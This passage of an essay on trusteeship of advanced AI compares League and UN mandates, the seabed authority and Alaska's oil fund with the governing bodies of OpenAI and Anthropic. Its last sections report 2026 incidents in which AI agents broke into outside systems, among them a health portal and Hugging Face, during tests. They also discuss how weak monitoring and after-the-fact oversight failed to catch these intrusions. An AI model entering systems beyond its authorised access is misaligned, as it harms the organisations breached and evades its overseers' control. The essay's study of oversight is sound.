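During a long reflection, somebody would also have to stop those who didn't want to wait. A country that already knows what future it wants gains nothing from a century of debate and may lose its chance to bring that future about. William MacAskill, who also supports a long reflection, admits a paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022): people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else. Those institutions would need an end date, and whoever declared the discussion finished would have the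 same power as a guardian who decides when a child has grown up.

Unelected trustees could be required to publish their plan, wait several years and obtain the consent of bodies they didn't appoint before taking any irreversible step. This wouldn't guarantee a wise decision, but it would give opponents time to organise.

### Penalties that somebody can enforce

Suppose the council discovers the secret deal after eighteen months. It dismisses the five trustees, a court annuls the agreement, and newspapers everywhere condemn them, but someone still has to switch off the stronger version. The police can cut the power if it runs in a country that the favoured government doesn't control, but the court's order may achieve nothing if that government has a copy on its own machines, guarded by its own soldiers.

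Grant and Keohane say that those who would hold the powerful to account "need power themselves". A council that threatens to withhold money, or an engineer who refuses to cooperate, has power over the trustees only while the trustees need that money or work. A strong enough AI could earn the money and do the engineering, and it could also help the trustees resist the police. So outsiders need to secure the means to stop the system while the trustees still depend on them. They must also keep those means afterwards, when the trustees will have the most to gain by taking them away.

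## What earlier international and public trusts achieved

Governments have put land, minerals and money in trust for whole peoples, though nobody has held a superintelligence in trust. Three cases with long records are the territories that the League of Nations and later the United Nations supervised, the deep seabed, and Alaska's oil money. The same five questions apply to each: who appointed the trustees, what duty they owed, who could inspect their work, who could sue or remove them, and how the arrangement changed or ended.

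### The League's mandates

After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Each governing power received a "mandate" to run its territory under the supervision of the League of Nations, rather than annexing it. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation".

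The inhabitants had little say in who governed them. Under the Covenant, the wishes of the former Ottoman communities were supposed to be a principal consideration. In 1919 an American commission toured Syria and reported strong opposition to French rule. The victors gave France the mandate anyway, and French troops took Damascus in July 1920.

In Africa and the Pacific, the governing power had to suppress the slave trade and could not build military bases or train the inhabitants as soldiers except for local defence. Within these limits, South Africa could rule South West Africa, now Namibia, as part of its own territory.

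A commission of about ten experts met in Geneva to check how the powers governed their mandates. Most members came from countries without mandates, though several had been colonial officials. They read each power's annual report and questioned the official it sent. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission could only give advice. It couldn't visit the territories, and in 1927 the League's Council refused to let it hear petitioners in person.

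In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa who hunted with dogs, resisted a steep dog tax. South Africa sent troops and aircraft, which killed more than a hundred people, including women and children. The commission questioned South African officials and criticised their actions, but South Africa faced no penalty.

The historian Susan Pedersen concludes in *The Guardians* (2015) that the League couldn't make the governing powers rule differently, but did make them claim in public that they did. Michael Callahan, who studied the British and French mandates in Africa, thinks supervision restrained both countries somewhat. For example, the mandate was one obstacle to a British plan to join Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, to Kenya, where white settlers had much more power.

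### Visits and petitions under the United Nations

The United Nations took over in 1945 with stronger rules and oversight. Eleven territories became "trust territories", and the countries governing them now had to help them towards self-government or independence. A Trusteeship Council, split evenly between countries that governed trust territories and countries that didn't, could receive petitions directly and send missions to inspect conditions.

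In 1954 one mission suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable. The next year Julius Nyerere, who led the main nationalist party, put his case to the Trusteeship Council in New York. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, much sooner than the mission had suggested.

Judging by the dates, the Council's supervision brought independence forward by a year or two at most. Ordinary colonies near the territories it supervised became independent at about the same time, Uganda in 1962 and Kenya in 1963. Italy governed part of Somalia under an agreement with a fixed ten-year term and left on schedule in July 1960, but British Somaliland, a neighbouring colony with no such agreement, had become independent five days earlier. Supervision may have had a wider effect by spreading the idea that foreign rule should end, but nobody can measure that.

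Supervision was weakest for trust territories governed by the most powerful countries. The United States ran a group of Pacific islands as a "strategic" trust territory, supervised by the Security Council, where it had a veto. Between 1948 and 1958 it exploded 65 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands. After fallout from a 1954 test made islanders ill, they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, but the tests continued for four more years.

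The islands left trusteeship in stages. Palau came last because its constitution restricted nuclear weapons, and for years a new agreement with the United States fell short of the large majority it needed from voters. Palau became independent in October 1994. The Trusteeship Council then suspended its work, though it still formally exists.

### South Africa refuses to leave

When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa declined to put South West Africa under United Nations trusteeship and asked to annex it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa didn't have to sign a trusteeship agreement, but still had its duties under the mandate and couldn't change the territory's status alone. The opinion wasn't binding, and South Africa rejected United Nations supervision.

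Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa in 1960, arguing that apartheid, its system of racial segregation, violated its duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being. In 1962 the court agreed by eight votes to seven to hear the case. In July 1966 the judges divided seven to seven, and the president's casting vote went against Ethiopia and Liberia. The court held that they had no legal right of their own at stake, because South Africa had owed its general duties regarding the inhabitants to the League, which had dissolved twenty years earlier.

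The families who sued over the Missouri ranch lost for a similar reason, but Missouri's attorney general could sue instead, while South West Africa had nobody who could.

That October the General Assembly voted to end the mandate, and in 1971 the court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal. South Africa stayed until 1990, when it left after a long guerrilla war, international sanctions and a wider settlement that also took Cuban troops out of neighbouring Angola. The court's opinions helped to justify the pressure that others had to apply.

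### The colonial critique

Many people think trusteeship was a politer form of colonial rule. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), the political theorist William Bain objects to the idea itself as well as the practice. Trusteeship treats some adults as unfit to run their own affairs and puts someone who supposedly knows better in charge. Bain argues that even an honest trustee therefore treats them as inferiors, which is incompatible with equal human dignity. He was writing while the United Nations was running Kosovo, soon after it had run East Timor, and he warned against reviving trusteeship.

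In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. This removed the governing powers' best excuse for staying, which was that a people was not yet ready, a judgment those powers had made themselves.

The legal scholar Antony Anghie also argues that the mandates kept territories open to outsiders who wanted their raw materials. Nauru, a small Pacific island, is an example. Australia ran it on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and a commission owned by the three governments sold its phosphate cheaply to their farmers. By the time Nauru became independent in 1968, mining had ruined about a third of the island. Nauru sued in 1989, which it could do only because it had become a state, and Australia settled four years later for 107 million Australian dollars.

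In 1919, however, the victors were considering annexation, not self-government, and even weak supervision was better than none. Bain's objection has less force against a fund that pays out the income from AI, which wouldn't rule anybody. It applies fully to trustees who, until they judge humanity ready, would decide what people may do with AI. Such trustees might treat rich and poor countries alike, unlike the League, but they would still claim to know better than everyone else.

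### The seabed's trustees

The International Seabed Authority, which holds the deep seabed's minerals for humanity, has never governed people, so the colonial critique barely applies to it. But the United States, Britain and West Germany, which were among the countries best able to mine the seabed, disliked its original terms and refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982. To win such countries over, a 1994 agreement dropped the production limits that would have protected mines on land and the requirement that mining companies share their technology. It also ended guaranteed funding for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and required it to begin with joint ventures. Finally, it gave groups of countries on the Authority's Council, including the big consumers and the big investors, the power to block decisions.

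The poorer beneficiaries gave up much of what the trust had promised them in order to bring in the United States, the most powerful country. Britain and Germany joined. The American government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention.

The agreement also gave a lot of influence to the Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews mining applications and now has 41 members. If the Commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. Governments elect the Commission's members, but most of its meetings are closed.

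### What humanity has received

Humanity has received no income from seabed mining so far. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, report that the Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but no company has applied to it for permission to mine commercially, and nobody has begun commercial seabed mining anywhere. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the "common heritage fund" that might one day distribute any such income as a concept still in development.

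Even successful mining might not pay much. One delegate warned in July that the Authority might earn "little money", and it would also need to compensate countries whose mines on land lost business. If a billion dollars a year remained, to use an invented figure, each person on Earth would get about 12 cents a year.

The trust has had smaller benefits. Contractors have to train people from developing countries, and their surveys have added to what scientists know about the deep sea. The seabed is still intact, which counts as a success for the 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause on mining, though this is partly because the engineering is difficult and profits are uncertain.

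The Authority has been trying for years to finish its rules for commercial mining, and dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that its July meeting ended without them. Part of the delay comes from gaps in what scientists know. But the delay leaves companies that have spent heavily on exploration waiting, and gives them a reason to seek permission elsewhere.

### Disputes over the Authority's independence

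Critics accused Michael Lodge, the Authority's previous Secretary-General, of being too close to mining companies, which he denied. When he stood for another term in 2024, the member governments instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer. The governments that had given Lodge his power took it back, which is a kind of accountability the League's commission never had.

In 2026 critics objected to decisions by the member governments themselves. The governments gave mining companies provisional observer status at the Authority's meetings, which Greenpeace called a scandalous conflict of interest, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*. Observers can't vote, and environmental groups have long had the same status, so the charge is a little overstated. A better complaint is that governments made several decisions in long private sessions and approved them in the Council's last hour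 without discussing them openly. They also again postponed a review of whether the Authority is doing its job for the benefit of humanity.

Many members take little part. Only 85 of the roughly 170 member countries sent representatives to the Assembly in July. Forty-nine members were at least two years behind on their contributions, and six of those had never paid anything. Beneficiaries in these countries can hardly count on their governments to supervise the trustees.

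Mining contractors were the first to sue the Authority. In 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their contracts, soon after The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, said it would ask the United States for permission to mine. Two of the firm's subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, one sponsored by Tonga and the other by Nauru. They asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court in Hamburg, to suspend the inquiry.

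ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order* (2026) sets out the Chamber's ruling of 18 July 2026 in the Nauru case. The judges let the inquiry continue, but unanimously ordered the International Seabed Authority to respect due process and explain its questions well enough for the company to answer them. They also noted that the Convention forbids them to review how the Authority uses its discretion, so they could decide whether it was treating a contractor fairly but not whether its choices were good for humanity.

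In *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026), The Metals Company welcomed the orders as proof of "meaningful judicial oversight". Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026) points out that the orders also preserve the Authority's power to supervise its contractors. Both readings are fair, but a fisherman or an unborn child has no way to bring a case to the Chamber, unlike contractors and member states.

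During the same session, the Council extended the exploration contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary. Many governments said the extension shouldn't affect the inquiry. Greenpeace had warned that companies would see a lack of consequences as permission to act unilaterally.

### A licence from Washington

The American plan relies on a 1980 law that lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to mine the international seabed. Congress meant the law to apply only until a treaty was ready. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing.

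NOAA simplified its rules in January 2026, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) says the firm had increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of that area overlap with areas that its sister companies explore under contract with the Authority. Greenpeace says the American application drew on data those companies collected there, so work done under the Authority's contracts may have helped the firm bypass the Authority.

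Other firms have followed. Alberts and Alegría find that the American claims and applications in the main area of interest, between Hawaii and Mexico, cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining there. Some also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries.

No company had an American permit to mine commercially by late November 2026. NOAA had "certified" one application to explore, meaning it judged the company and its plans good enough to go forward. Two conservation groups sued over this on 30 September because the agency had kept the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

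NOAA expects to decide by mid-December on The Metals Company's larger application, to explore and mine. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the project, explains that this decision covers only certification and that an environmental review and more public comments would follow. The title of Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) makes the decision sound like the final step. The company hopes to finish the process by March 2027, and a NOAA official has promised a first mining permit within twelve months, according to amandavandyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

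The American government argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a treaty it never joined can't take that freedom away. Carvalho says any mining outside the Authority would violate international law. The American position is awkward because the United States voted for the 1970 declaration that called the seabed the common heritage of mankind. But that declaration wasn't a treaty, and no court has settled whether the principle now binds countries outside the Convention.

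The Authority has no navy, so it depends on its members to act against mining outside the Convention. In July they couldn't agree even to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for its opinion on such mining. They may have more power on land. The Metals Company is looking at existing overseas plants to process its nodules, and the Convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules. A member country could therefore turn the cargo away if it were willing to forgo the metal to protect the trust.

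American law gives outsiders a better chance in court than the trust does. It lets anyone with a "valid legal interest" that the mining may harm sue NOAA or a permit holder. A conservation group in Hawaii could try to sue under that law, but it has no similar right against the Authority.

### Alaska's oil money

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create a permanent fund, which the Seabed Authority has only discussed doing. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and other minerals must go into the fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. The governor appoints six trustees, two of them from the cabinet, to oversee the investments, and legislators decide how to use the earnings.

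Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the earnings of its Permanent Fund. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hasn't reduced the share of Alaskans who work, although more of them work part-time.

For over thirty years the state calculated the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 the state had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued.

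The plaintiffs argued that the formula had already committed the money, but Alaska's supreme court disagreed in August 2017. The constitution generally bars the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for putting money into the fund but not for paying dividends out of it. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. The plaintiffs got a clear ruling within a year, but it established that no beneficiary had a right to the money.

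Alaska's voters also failed to get the full dividend restored. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore it and pay back what people had missed, but legislators wouldn't fund all of it. The formula is still in the law, though legislators now choose the amount each year. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) gives the 2026 figures. The extra $200 came from oil revenue that rose because of the American war on Iran, and KYUK's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026) reports that schools received $115 million from the same windfall.

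The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $91.9 billion in mid-2026 and had sent the state $3.8 billion over the year, about two-thirds of the revenue the state could spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The site drafts its articles with AI, so the figures deserve some caution. A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs about $600 million, so most of the money now pays for public services. Alaskans still benefit, since they pay no state income tax, but a smaller dividend takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's.

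Future Alaskans may also be losing out. Legislators are supposed to move some of the fund's earnings into its protected principal each year to offset inflation, but Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that they went a second year in a row without doing so. The money is still invested, but a simple majority of legislators can spend it.

Norway saves its oil money in a fund that pays no dividends to citizens. The finance ministry owns the fund on the public's behalf, the central bank invests it abroad, and parliament decides how much to spend. Under a rule that the parties have broadly accepted since 2001, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return, which it now puts at 3 per cent a year. The rule isn't in the constitution, so a majority in parliament could drop it. Norwegians have kept to it fairly well, perhaps because households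 don't expect payments from the fund and every party expects to need the money when it governs. This suggests that broad political agreement can protect a trust as well as a court can. A world fund would need such agreement among countries that trust one another much less than Norway's parties do.

### What the cases have in common

| | Mandates and trust territories | International Seabed Authority | Alaska Permanent Fund |
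|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the trustees? | The victors of the world wars, in agreements that the League or the United Nations approved | Member governments, by election | The governor |
| What duty do they owe? | To promote the inhabitants' well-being and, after 1945, their progress towards self-government | To manage the minerals for humanity, share the benefits fairly and protect marine life | To invest the money prudently and keep the principal safe |
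| Who can inspect? | The League's commission, on paper; later, United Nations missions on the spot | Member governments and observers, though much happens in private | Legislators, auditors and the public |
| Who can sue or remove them? | Almost nobody in practice, as Ethiopia and Liberia found | Member states and contractors can sue; governments can vote leaders out | Residents can sue the state; voters can replace the governor and legislators |
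| How did it change or end? | The last territory became independent in 1994 | Rich countries obtained new terms in 1994; the United States is now trying to go around it | The governor cut the dividend in 2016; legislators now set it yearly |

In all three cases, a party more powerful than the trustees or beneficiaries could change or ignore the terms. South Africa ignored the General Assembly, the United States obtained a weaker seabed treaty and then stayed out of it, and Alaska's governor halved the dividend with a veto. It was much easier to get information than to impose penalties, as Grant and Keohane would expect. The League's commission, for example, knew within about a year what had happened to the Bondelswarts.

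Precise rules lasted better than broad duties. Alaska's legislators have respected the ban on spending the principal for fifty years, and Italy left Somalia when its ten years were up. People can see at once when somebody breaks such a rule. They can argue for decades about whether a government has promoted "well-being", and Ethiopia and Liberia did so for six years without getting a ruling. But precision wasn't enough by itself. Alaska's dividend formula was also precise, but it was only an ordinary law, and the state stopped following it in the first serious budget shortage.

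### Why AI is different

These records are a poor guide to a technology that changes quickly. Seabed nodules grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so they will hardly change if the International Seabed Authority spends another decade on its rules. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI compute would increase more than a thousandfold in six years, which is how long the South West Africa case lasted, and a ruling on AI that took as long would concern systems no longer in use.

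AI can also give its holder the power to resist supervision. South Africa resisted for decades, but it needed soldiers, foreign trade and loans, and the war and sanctions made each more expensive. A government with a strong enough AI might replace many of the soldiers and do without much of the trade. The American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands may be the closest parallel, because the trustee, the United States, controlled the most powerful weapons in the world, and its supervisors could only recommend precautions.

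In one respect, the supervisors of AI are better placed than the League was. Few companies make advanced chips, so a council that could stop deliveries would have a penalty from the first day, whereas opponents of South African rule spent decades assembling sanctions. The penalty works only while the trustees still need new chips and the chip makers' own governments cooperate.

The territories' trustees also had more reason to leave as time passed. By the late 1950s, Britain and France found colonies expensive to hold and embarrassing to defend, and Nyerere's supporters could make Tanganyika harder to govern each year. By contrast, an advanced AI would probably become more valuable to its trustees every year, and the people asking for it back might have less and less bargaining power.

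## The trustees of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic already have small unelected bodies charged with looking after humanity's interests. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Neither body holds AI in trust in the strict legal sense, because the companies own their models, but no other institution comes as close. OpenAI's nonprofit has also tried to use its strongest power.

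### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. As with other charities, the state's attorney general acts for the beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them as "all of humanity". The attorney general therefore represents humanity in dealings with OpenAI, but only voters in Delaware, which has about one in 8,000 of the world's people, elect her.

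In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a business under the nonprofit and capped investors' profits. The nonprofit's directors kept control. On 17 November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026), but a law firm that later reviewed the firing for a new board attributed it to a loss of trust and ruled out worries about product safety.

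Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many had a lot of money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

The directors' legal authority gave them control of the model weights, but Microsoft supplied the chips and the employees knew how to build the next model. The directors could therefore destroy OpenAI but couldn't make it do what they wanted. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft would then have had both the staff and the chips, with no nonprofit in control of either.

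Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after the food company Unilever bought it. A political dispute over the brand led several American states to withdraw almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. A critic named Fried complained that the board's members could do as they liked and "couldn't easily be removed". OpenAI's directors had similar legal protection, but their employees were able to remove them by threatening to resign.

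### The restructuring of 2025

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked on it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and the two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025.

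The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It dropped its cap on profits. According to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $25 billion for health and AI safety, which is about $3 for each person on Earth.

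The foundation's control comes from special "Class N" shares and doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) says that only the foundation may appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove them, although the memorandum doesn't say that nobody else can. The company needs the foundation's written approval before it may:

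- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell itself, or agree to a sale of its main assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry a vote on directors;
- amend its founding documents in a way that singles out the Class N shares and weakens them.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but can't be a board member.

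On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, calls this part of the agreement a "critical foundational requirement" in its *November update*. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a safety question. Launching a model in March instead of June affects both safety and revenue, and a director who wanted the revenue could call it a business decision. The agreement's wording makes this harder, because the rule covers everything the committee decides, including the launch date if the committee takes it up.

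However, most of the foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required only two exceptions, Kolter and one other person, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange the second. A director who serves on both boards may have to approve a product launch for the company and then judge for the foundation whether that approval was right. These directors must take a yearly course, taught partly by the company's compliance officer, on their duty to the mission.

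The campaigner Robert Weissman said that the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to overrule the business. But the nonprofit lost, so the episode does little to show that it has real control.

### Who can make the foundation act

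If OpenAI wanted to release a dangerous model and the committee did nothing, the attorneys general could argue in court that the foundation's directors had broken their duty to the mission. Disputes over the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco. Most other people would probably have no right to sue.

Bonta's office has some ways to find out if something is wrong. Senior managers from the company must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The foundation must give his office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, to a new mission or to weaker Class N rights. His office may hire experts to examine such a change, at the foundation's expense.

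But these terms only entitle Bonta's office to a warning. They don't give it a veto or let it stop a release. The foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares altogether. Bonta would presumably hear about it beforehand and could sue, but he would have only three weeks to prepare a case about one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Elon Musk, who helped found the nonprofit, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. He accuses Altman of a "long con", in a phrase quoted by The Brussels Times. His lawsuit failed because he filed it too late, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of his donations. Jennings and Bonta did not settle that question either, because they negotiated over what OpenAI would do next.

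### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". That form allows directors to put the public ahead of profit but doesn't ensure that anyone will choose directors who want to. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the founders therefore added a body of trustees who would elect a gradually increasing number of directors through special "Class T" stock.

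The trust is supposed to have five members, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms, and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic. Robert Dahl worried about guardians who choose their successors, and these trustees also take advice from the company they oversee. The short terms do little to reassure outsiders, who have no vote on renewing them.

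Anthropic's trustees can't themselves dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that they act through the directors, whom they elect and can remove. Anthropic's filing for its share sale also denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who thought a model was unsafe could advise the company to hold it back, then try to persuade the directors, then replace those who disagreed, but the company might release the model before this process was complete.

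The trust's majority on the board was also fragile. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of early October. The trust had four of the seven seats, but only three of its choices were in office: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

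Narasimhan had joined only in April. If loops is right about who elected whom, the directors chosen by the trust were a majority of the board for seven weeks at most before Kreps left. For months afterwards, Amodei and the other two directors could have outvoted the trust's directors. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the empty seat. They may have had good reasons to wait, since few people understand AI, have no conflict of interest and want the job, but in the meantime their power to choose a majority gave them less influence than it seemed to.

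The trust has a right to advance notice of certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and could then ask its directors to oppose them. In October, loops complained that outsiders couldn't read the trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might require the trustees to choose directors in particular ways.

### What the share sale revealed

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, published a version in October and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. To sell the shares, it had to explain more about who could overrule the trustees, which critics had been asking for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier online essay, argued that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trustees could do anything stockholders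 disliked.

Abolishing the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block this. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to "neutralize" the trustees in a fight over safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing in much the same way.

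Employees have a strong motive to join such an alliance. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, and a long delay to a new model could sharply reduce the shares' value. Anthropic's employees may be able to vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023.

The founders have also given themselves new power through Founder LLC, a company they own that holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders directs that share, so any four of them can decide how its votes are cast. Public shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, however many shares Anthropic sells them.

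This protects the company from investors who want it to hurry. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, they would have had to accept, because he offered so much. Anthropic's directors can turn down a high price for the sake of the mission, and the founders' votes make it hard for investors to punish the directors for doing so. The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which may weaken their interest in the share price. But their votes would also protect them if they abandoned the mission themselves.

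News reports differ slightly on how many directors the trust now controls. NPR says four of the seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says the trust elects three directly and nominates a seventh, potentially tie-breaking director, who can take the seat only if the board's nominating committee consents. Both accounts can be true if NPR counts the seventh director as one of the trust's. Head Topics compiles its articles partly with AI, which is a reason for some caution about its version.

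If it is right, who sits on the nominating committee matters a great deal. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can choose most of the board, and such companies don't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's power over the board would have helped a founder gain a say in the trust's most important choice.

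The trustees should gain power as the founders leave. Once most founders have gone, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder. The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. But Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and the most dangerous decisions may come while the founders are still there.

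### The incidents of 2026

Agents built by both companies got into outside systems in 2026. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. An OpenAI agent entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Other OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of two American government agencies without the company noticing. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions.

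Both companies paused some of their work during the summer, and OpenAI did so again in September, but outsiders can't tell from a pause who decided on it. OpenAI's safety committee may have ordered one, or Altman may have acted before it needed to. The California agreement requires a public report each year on OpenAI's progress towards its mission, but it doesn't require the committee to publish its orders. The committee could have blocked a launch in private or asked no hard questions, and the public might not have heard about either. Anthropic's trustees could likewise have pressed for a pause through their directors without announcing it. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether these bodies worked from the pauses or from silence about their part in them.

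The incidents do reveal a gap in the information OpenAI's committee is guaranteed. According to a New York Times report cited by Görgen, employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Monitoring is part of the committee's job, but Kolter is guaranteed only the information that the company's board receives. That wouldn't include a warning that went no higher than a manager, or the intrusions that OpenAI itself had missed.

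The committee's best-known power, halting a release, may also come too late, because an agent can break into another company's computers during a test, before anyone has proposed releasing it. The committee can also approve or reject safety practices during development, so it could probably insist on better monitoring or a halt to testing. But it would need to know about the problem before the agent got out.

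### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump also signed. It is voluntary. According to Görgen, it encourages each company to:

- put internal controls on how it trains its models;
- appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems;
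- hire an outside auditor, who would report to an independent committee.

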